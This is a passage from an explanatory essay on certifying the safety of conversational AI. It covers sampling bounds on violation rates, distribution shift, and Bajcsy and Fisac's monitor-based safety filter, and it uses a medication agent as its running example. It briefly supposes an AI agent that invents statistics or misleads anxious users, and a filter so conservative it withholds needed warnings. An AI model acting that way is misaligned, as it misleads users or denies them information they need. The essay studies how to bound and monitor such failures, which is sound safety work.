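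This guarantee needs no user model. The program's rules are known because the language defines them, and the designers only have to agree which information may flow where. But the labels record where information came from, not whether it is true. If the model invents a statistic in a conversation that contains nothing secret or untrusted, it still gets a clean label.

### Counting violations in a sample

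Designers who can't calculate how often violations occur can estimate the rate by sampling conversations. If a proportion p of conversations contain a violation, the probability of finding none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is below 5 per cent whenever p is greater than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for n = 300 is 0.0099. So if 300 randomly chosen conversations contain no violation, the designers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. A single violation among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations without a violation.

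A violation rate of 1 per cent per conversation may still be too high. If conversations are independent, someone who talks to the agent once a day would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one violation within a year. The 300 conversations must also be independent, so ten conversations with each of thirty users don't qualify.

The sample should consist of whole conversations, because bounds for single turns weaken quickly when combined. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 0.99 whatever came before, multiplying these bounds gives a guaranteed probability of only 0.82 that all turns are safe in a twenty-turn conversation, and 0.37 in a hundred-turn one. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens such bounds by grouping similar turns and treating the transitions between groups separately. In one reported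 case, this roughly doubles the guaranteed probability.

A person or a program also has to recognise the violations. If a detector finds only four fifths of them, the bound rises from 0.99 to 1.24 per cent. Designers can find invented claims by checking a transcript against a source of facts, but to find false beliefs they have to ask the users. They cannot tell from any single conversation whether David would have believed the same thing without the invented claim, however many conversations they collect.

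The bound applies only to the population that the sample came from. Suppose the agent misleads a fifth of highly anxious users and nobody else, and 2 per cent of its users are highly anxious. The overall rate is 0.4 per cent, and a sample of 300 conversations has a 30 per cent chance of containing no violation. If it contains none, the designers correctly report a rate below 1 per cent. Later, an anxiety clinic adopts the agent, and half of the agent's users are now highly anxious. The rate rises to 10 per cent although the agent hasn't changed.

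More conversations with the original users would not have protected the designers against this. If they had suspected that anxiety matters, they could have sampled 300 users from each group. If neither sample contained a violation, they could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate was at most about 1.2 per cent for any mixture of the two groups. That bound would no longer hold if people within a group began to react differently, or if an update changed the agent.

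Researchers have begun to publish such bounds for language models. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) draws sequences of queries from a stated distribution, judges the model's replies, and bounds the probability of a catastrophic reply in a multi-turn conversation. *BEAVER* (2025) works with single prompts. From 300 prompts, it concludes with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the hostile contexts in a privacy test are risky for each of five models. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent lowers such bounds by one or two percentage points.

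Both studies replace the user with a distribution of queries, so their results depend on the choice of queries but not on a theory of how people think. The 42 per cent figure is for hostile prompts and would probably be much too high for patients asking about their pills.

### Proofs for every user within limits

A proof can also cover many users at once if it assumes limits on how they react instead of an exact rule. Control engineers use this method to keep aircraft apart, by limiting how much thrust each aircraft can apply and then proving that no permitted manoeuvre leads to a collision. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposes extending the method to conversations. In its model, the human has a hidden internal state of beliefs and intentions. The AI has its own representation of the situation, which determines a set of actions the human might take next. A proof has to cover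 every action in this set, as if an opponent were choosing.

The proposed safety filter has three parts: a fallback strategy that only tries to avoid disaster, a monitor, and a rule for stepping in. Before each message, the monitor checks whether the fallback would still work afterwards. If not, the filter replaces the message. The accompanying theorem states that if the monitor accepts the starting state, the AI's representation never enters the set of failures, whatever the rest of the software proposes and however the human acts within the assumed limits. This is because each message that passes leaves the fallback available for the next one. In one example, a chatbot helps a child make popcorn. Telling the child to use a bowl does no immediate harm, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave, so the filter specifies a microwave-safe one.

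Suppose the medication agent's user has a level of doubt about the drug that ranges from 0 to 10 and starts at 2, and the user stops taking the drug if it reaches 10. The agent should give three honest warnings without raising the doubt to 10, and it can give explanations between them. What the designers can prove depends on the limits they assume.

| Assumed limits | What the agent can safely say |
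|---|---|
| a warning adds at most 2 | three warnings in a row |
| a warning adds at most 3, an explanation removes at least 1 | three warnings with explanations in between |
| a warning adds at most 3, an explanation may remove nothing | at most two warnings |
| any message may add any amount | nothing |
| doubt may rise by any amount without a message | no guarantee, even if it stays silent |

In the second row, the highest possible doubt goes from 2 to 5, 4, 7, 6 and 9. The proof covers users who react strongly to one warning and not at all to the next, and the designers don't have to know who they are. Wider limits cover more people but allow the agent to say less. In the fourth row, the agent keeps its guarantee only by withholding warnings that the patient needs. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that rigidly pessimistic limits often make systems overly conservative, and regard finding the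 right degree of pessimism as an open problem.

The designers still have to assume something about the transition rules, but the assumption is weaker and easier to test. They assume only a limit on how far doubt rises after a warning, whatever the cause, so they can measure doubt before and after without knowing how it would have changed otherwise. If none of 300 randomly chosen users exceeds the limit for the first warning, the designers can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 1 per cent of such users would. An average wouldn't be enough here either, because it can stay within the limit while some users exceed it.

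Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that a language model could help set the limits by generating possible human responses. These responses may reveal that a limit is too narrow, but they can't show that it is wide enough. The theorem also guarantees only that the agent's own representation stays out of the failure set. If the agent estimates the user's doubt at 3 when it is 8, the user may stop taking the drug while the agent's representation still looks safe. The proof therefore requires that the agent never rule out the user's true state, though the agent doesn't need to know that state exactly.

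Bajcsy and Fisac avoid some of the disagreement over properties by restricting safety to critical needs, such as not suffering injury or financial ruin. That leaves out most false beliefs, including David's.

### The case for a world model that includes people

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that evaluations alone are insufficient for safety-critical systems and proposes guarantees based on three components: a world model, which predicts the effects of the AI's output; a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. When the output is advice to a patient, its effects depend on how the patient interprets it, so the world model has to include a user model.

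The proposal ranks world models by level. Level 0 has no world model, and Level 1 has a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, such as a simulated patient built on a language model. Probabilistic programs, which state explicitly how likely each event is, could reach Level 4 or 5. A pharmacist could read such a program, find a rule that highly anxious users always calm down after an explanation, and object to it. Being able to read the rules is an advantage over a simulator, but it doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

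*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a world model must include the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one, and that an AI system needs an explicit model of its common ground with the user, roughly what both take for granted in the conversation. It recommends implementing these models with symbolic AI or established software engineering instead of neural networks, so that people can prove things about them. This seems more feasible for common ground than for a whole mind, because a program can track part of the common ground from what the parties say. However, an insincere "OK" would make its record inaccurate.

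A quantitative guarantee must also include the chance that the user model is wrong. Suppose the designers prove that violations occur in at most 1% of conversations with users who fit the model, and are 90% sure that a given user fits it. They can then guarantee only that the probability of a violation with that user is at most 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%. Raising their confidence in the user model to 99% would reduce this bound to about 2%, while proving that violations never occur with users who fit the model would reduce it only to 10%.
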